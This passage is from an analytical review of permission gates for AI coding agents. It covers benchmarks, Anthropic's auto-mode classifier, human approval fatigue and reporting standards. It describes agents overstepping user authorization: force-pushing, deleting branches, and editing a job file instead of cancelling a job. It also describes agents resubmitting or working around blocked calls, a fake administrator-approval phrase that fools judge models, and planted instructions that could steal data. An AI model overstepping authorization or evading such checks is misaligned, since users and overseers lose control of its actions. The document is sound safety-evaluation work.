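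Policy-Guard blocked more than Tool-Guard but made agents only slightly safer. Agents made a forbidden call or an unauthorized change in 17.3% of attack episodes without a guard, 8.4% with Tool-Guard, and 6.6% with Policy-Guard.

Agents can also give up so early that the attack never happens. In a harder version of the test, the customer makes a legitimate request first and starts the attack later. With Policy-Guard, the agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 handed over to a person before the attack in 19 episodes, compared with 1 without a guard. On GPT-5.6 Sol, it did so in 29 episodes, compared with 2. The benchmark leaves these episodes out of its failure rate. *TACT-Bench* points out that part of the guard's apparent benefit therefore comes from agents quitting earlier rather than resisting the attack better. Any evaluation that drops unfinished episodes can overstate a heavy blocker's benefit,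 so it should report how many it dropped.

### From flagged calls to interrupted episodes

False positives add up over a task, as the first section showed for a rate of 1% per call. If 5% of authorized calls are flagged and flags are independent, the chance of at least one flag in n authorized calls is 1 − 0.95^n. That is 40% for 10 calls, 69% for 23 and 92% for 50.

Flags often cluster, because a gate that misjudges one step of a task is likely to misjudge similar steps. Clustering lowers the share of episodes with a flag. That share equals the average number of flags per episode divided by the average number per flagged episode. At the 5% rate, an episode of 23 calls has 1.15 flags on average. If flagged episodes average two flags each, about 58% of episodes have a flag, compared with 69% if flags were independent.

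Even with clustering, stopping at the first flag can be impractical. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, set a detector's threshold to flag 5% of benign calls and found that stopping at any flag would halt most benign episodes.

Inside the loop, retries produce clusters of flags. An agent that submits the same refused call three times adds three flags, but only one task is interrupted. Evaluators should therefore report the flag rate both per call and per episode, and count repeated submissions separately. The two rates can be close when episodes are short. Policy-Guard blocked about 29% of the calls it checked in benign episodes and interrupted 25% of those episodes, which contained only about one checked call each.

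### A reporting standard

Ray proposes that anyone who publishes results for a gate should state at least the following:

- the policy that the gate enforces and the trusted information that it can consult
- the target miss rate and false-block rate, not AUROC alone
- whether the agent can see that the gate blocked a call, with paired reruns that can reveal changes in its behavior
- for any guaranteed miss rate, the cases used for calibration, the reason to expect future cases to resemble them, and how far an attacker could raise the miss rate.

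An attacker may be able to change the text that the judge reads. Ray added a 16-token claim of administrator approval to the 35 attacker goals from AgentDojo and kept the threshold at 50. Gemma-2-9B's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%, and 8 of the 11 judges in this test missed significantly more violations than before.

For gates that change what the agent does, Ray also asks for task success and the total cost over the episode. A threshold that blocks everything should be reported as vacuous, even though it meets its target. Reruns of a few chosen gates measure only those gates, not the best tradeoff that a different gate could reach.

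The standard doesn't call for a random gate at the same flag rate or a second ungated run. Both would be worthwhile additions.

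## Deployed gates and the people who review their flags

Companies now run action gates in products people use every day. Their figures cover false alarms on ordinary work and how people answer approval requests, which benchmarks rarely measure. The best-documented case is auto mode, the gate in Claude Code, which Anthropic launched as a preview in March 2026 and opened to all users in July (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026).

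### A cautious first stage and a second that reasons

Many of the agent's actions never reach auto mode's classifier, which is the last of three tiers that Anthropic describes. In the first tier, tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run immediately, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. The second tier covers edits to files inside the project, which also run immediately because the user can review them later in version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

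The classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two stages. The first stage outputs yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err toward blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage receives the same input, reasons about it and makes the final decision.

Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of calls. The first is ordinary traffic from its own employees. The second contains real "overeager" actions, where the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. The third contains synthetic attempts to send private data out.

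| | False-positive rate, 10,000 real calls | Miss rate, 52 overeager actions | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Auto mode blocks a call only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can clear a false alarm from the first but can't catch a violation the first stage missed. A cautious first stage therefore makes sense if the second stage can separate violations from benign calls. It did so here, blocking about 89% of the overeager actions that reached it and about 5% of the benign ones. Even a first stage that flagged every call would block no legitimate work by itself, but the second stage's reasoning would then have to run on every call instead of about one in twelve.

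If one call in 1,000 is a violation, which is my assumption and not Anthropic's figure, precision is about 1% for the first stage alone and 17% for both stages together. In 10,000 calls, the second stage removes about 809 false blocks and lets through one more violation, so it is worth having unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false block. Youden's J is slightly higher for the first stage alone, at 0.85 against 0.83, because at this base rate it gives one miss the same weight as 999 false blocks.

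The miss rate is much less certain than the false-positive rate. Nine misses in 52 give 17%, with a Wilson interval from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out violations that nobody noticed. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include those that skip the classifier. If they do, the false-positive rate on the calls the classifier reviews is higher than 0.4%.

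In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" hasn't mentioned force-pushing, which can overwrite shared history. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the agent's own messages can't influence its decision and text planted in a file can't reach it directly. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at judging overeager actions. Removing the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

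### What happens when denials pile up

Anthropic describes the limit of three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing toward something the user wouldn't want. The limit also keeps a gate that blocks nearly everything from stalling an agent for long. If a gate blocks 90% of authorized calls and its errors are independent, it will block the first three calls 73% of the time, and the agent will reach three denials in a row after an average of 3.7 calls.

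With the first stage alone, which has a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, the session would usually reach the twenty-denial limit first, after about 235 reviewed calls. Using both stages lowers the rate to 0.4%, so reaching twenty denials would take about 5,000 calls. Real false alarms tend to cluster, so the session would often reach the limits sooner.

Once a session reaches a limit, Claude Code asks the user to approve actions by hand. If nobody is there, it ends the process. A gate that blocks almost everything will therefore start escalating almost everything within a few calls, and its safety then depends on the reviewer.

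OpenAI also ends a Codex run after repeated denials. In its internal deployment, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. That is good for usability, but it doesn't show that the denials were correct, because an agent can also work around a mistaken denial.

### Auto mode on ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests where the goal is clear but the exact target isn't. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts that ask the agent to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The prompts vary in how explicit they are, how many items they could cover and how much harm a mistake could do. A fixed rule determines which items the user has authorized. For instance, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" covers only that user's jobs for that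 ticket.

The agent, running on Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. The classifier reviewed 160 of them.

| | Unsafe actions | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Allowed | 64 | 47 |
| Share blocked | 29.7% | 31.9% |

J is −0.02, so on these actions the classifier did no better than blocking 31% of calls at random. With so few actions, J could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.17 to 0.12, and the range would be wider after accounting for several actions coming from the same prompt. The classifier may have a little discriminating power here, but far less than on Anthropic's own data, where J was 0.83. This problem can't be seen from the flag rate alone, because 31% looks like the rate of a selective gate.

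The gate was also stricter, but no more accurate, on requests about high-impact systems, such as a production queue. It blocked 25% of unsafe actions and 35% of safe ones on those requests, compared with 12% and 9% on requests about low-impact systems. These figures include actions that skip the classifier.

There were 93 such actions, all edits to project files, and 51 of them were unsafe. For example, when the agent couldn't find the command for cancelling a job, it sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs instead. Counting these edits, auto mode allowed 81% of all unsafe actions. Even in the branch tasks, which involved only shell commands, the gate blocked just 5 of 22 unsafe actions, along with 2 of 10 safe ones. These tasks closely resemble an example Anthropic gives of what auto mode should block, in which an agent asked to "clean up old branches" deletes remote ones.

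The agent safely completed 38 tasks (29.7%) without a gate and 42 (32.8%) with auto mode. With auto mode, it safely completed five more service tasks and one fewer storage task. Ji and colleagues attribute the improvement to the blocking of unauthorized restarts, but they report that the gate blocked only one unsafe action in the service tasks. The gate's 13 false blocks in those tasks may have led the agent to use narrower commands. The difference could also be due to chance, since each prompt was run only once.

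Claude Opus labeled the actions using the fixed rule, and a person independently checked 50 of them. The two agreed on 44, for a kappa of 0.82. Ji and colleagues found that reversing the six disputed labels would barely change the overall miss rate. But the same 12% disagreement rate across all 253 actions would affect about 30 labels, so reversing only six understates the uncertainty.

Ji and colleagues don't think their results contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic measured accidental overreach in ordinary work, while AmPermBench deliberately places authorized and unauthorized targets side by side. The classifier also doesn't receive tool outputs, so it often can't determine who owns a job, a drawback Anthropic acknowledges. With the information available, the best achievable curve for these requests may be close to the diagonal.

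Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code upload will go to a public repository. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a retest by Apollo Research, a safety company, on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The revised classifier caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic doesn't give the false-positive rates before and after the change, so part of the gain could come from blocking more readily.

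### Effects that the command text doesn't show

A shell command can run code whose effects aren't visible in the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command to clear old build files and recompile a program. It deletes only the build files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because the projects define "clean" differently. A gate that reads only the request and the command can't distinguish these cases.

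Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each with a safe twin that has the same request and command but harmless code. Their gate, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated container and shows a model what happened. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks under Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% under six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe twins, while gates relying on text blocked dangerous commands and their safe twins alike.

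Auto mode was one of the six, but it ran with an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's classifier, so its result doesn't measure the deployed gate. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the container, so it disables outside network access while the command runs.

### A dangerous command among routine requests

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 1% were dangerous. Anthropic contrasts this rate with the 39% of plans that users reject, but people may reject a plan because they want something else.

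In the more direct August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it examined. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The vendor recorded each tester's decision, and auto mode judged the same commands.

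The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands either the testers or auto mode stopped, but not both, so the rest of the table can be calculated.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

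Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers refused about 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed, well below their overall refusal rate, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue would explain the testers' decline, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the planted command appeared. If it didn't, people who click quickly could be overrepresented among those who had already seen 50 prompts.

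Anthropic doesn't report how many benign commands the testers refused in those sessions, or how many auto mode would have blocked, so the 89% doesn't show that auto mode distinguishes dangerous commands from benign ones. The 0.4% false-positive rate from March makes indiscriminate blocking unlikely, but it comes from different traffic and an earlier version of the gate. For people, the nearest comparison is the 3% of prompts that users reject in ordinary use. Refusing 13.6% of dangerous commands is somewhat better than refusing 3% at random, and refusing 5% is barely better.

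Testers working on a made-up project also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve one action after another, but objects that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions. As a counterexample, he imagines project instructions that tell the agent to download files with an ordinary-looking package that steals all the data it can reach. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

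The claim he questions rests on a test by Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned. With auto mode on, none of its 720 attack attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But only 0.09% succeeded without any gate, or about 2 in 2,160 attempts across the three models. The models resisted nearly all the attacks themselves, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. A gate had more attacks to stop with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's reviewing model. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

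### Is escalating everything safe?

An escalated violation counts as caught in the gate's recall even if the reviewer then approves it. The share of violations stopped is the gate's recall multiplied by the reviewer's recall, so a gate that escalates everything stops only what the reviewer would stop alone.

In the example of 10,000 calls with 100 violations, reviewers would approve about 86 of the violations if they performed like Anthropic's testers, and about 95 if they performed like testers who had already seen 50 prompts. The useful gate lets through 10 violations when it blocks its 189 flagged calls without human review.

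If the useful gate escalated those flags instead, then by the same arithmetic reviewers would stop only 12 of the 100 violations. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because nearly half of those requests would be violations, while the study hid a single dangerous command among ordinary ones. Reviewers might look much more closely if every second request were a real problem, but the study didn't test that. Its conditions are close to those of a gate that escalates everything, so it is strongest as evidence against that design.

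Frequent prompts also lead people to switch the gate off. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover programs such as Python, through which an agent can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts disabled, and nobody reviews the violations in those sessions. For many users, the realistic alternative to a selective gate may be no gate at all, rather than a person carefully checking each step.

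Escalation can still work for a short list of serious actions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists actions that Claude Code doesn't approve automatically in any mode, such as commands it recognizes as deleting critical folders. Users can add their own. Such rules produce few prompts in ordinary work, so users have less reason to approve them without reading.

### How many approvals a policy demands

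In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) counted how often different rules would have interrupted 1,209 recorded benign runs containing 8,761 calls. Their rule requires approval when an action can't be fully undone. Once a session has read data, the rule also requires approval for any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They compared it with a simple rule based on whether a call reads or writes, and with one that requires approval only for high-severity actions.

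They also checked 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify the responsible action. The last column covers the 770 benign runs that originally completed their task.

| Rule | Approval requests in benign runs | Share of benign calls | Attack actions sent for approval | Successful benign runs without a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High severity only | 1,087 | 12.4% | 9 of 29 | 312 |
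| Read or write | 1,895 | 21.6% | 18 of 29 | 118 |
| Session guard | 1,904 | 21.7% | 29 of 29 | 119 |

The session guard does much better than chance, since asking about 22% of calls at random would have caught about 6 of the 29 attack actions. It caught 11 more than the read-or-write rule, with nine more requests. All 11 depend on treating a web visit as a possible leak, and when Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, the number caught fell back to 18. They excluded 18 other successful attacks because they couldn't tie them to a particular action.

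Even the session guard would have interrupted about 85% of the successful benign runs. It requests approval 1.6 times per run on average, so a person who supervised 32 runs in a row would answer about 50 requests. By that point, Anthropic's testers were refusing about 5% of dangerous commands. Even if reviewers refused 13.6% of the flagged attack actions, they would stop only about four of the 29 under the session guard and two or three under the read-or-write rule, so most of the guard's advantage would be lost in review.

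Waghmare and Sufi took these counts from stored runs and kept counting after requests that a person might have refused. The agent in those runs was also an old model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Figures from everyday use

Other companies report similarly low rates of interruption. OpenAI says Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with its reviewing model than in manual mode. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the gate in Cursor, another coding tool, blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked, though Gomes and McPeak don't say what blocked them.

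If 1% of those customers' actions were violations, at least 39% of their authorized actions were stopped. Cursor's current gate can't be blocking much more than 4% of the authorized actions it reviews, but its recall could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Gomes and McPeak tested their classifier on 6,122 labeled actions from internal use and on synthetic dangerous actions, but didn't publish either error rate.

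They ran the same cases repeatedly to find ones where the verdict changed. One example they give is a case that the gate allows six times and blocks four. An agent could probably get such a call through by resubmitting it a few times.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of session transcripts included a denial. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate work. But a gate that blocked 0.4% of reviewed calls at random would also produce denials in about 10% of sessions if sessions averaged about 26 reviewed calls.

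Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, looking for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found harm as serious as deleting production data in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and users chose their own mode. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he goes back to checking each call by hand when he works on production systems. If many others do the same, manual sessions will contain more of the work that can cause serious harm, whichever kind of review is safer.
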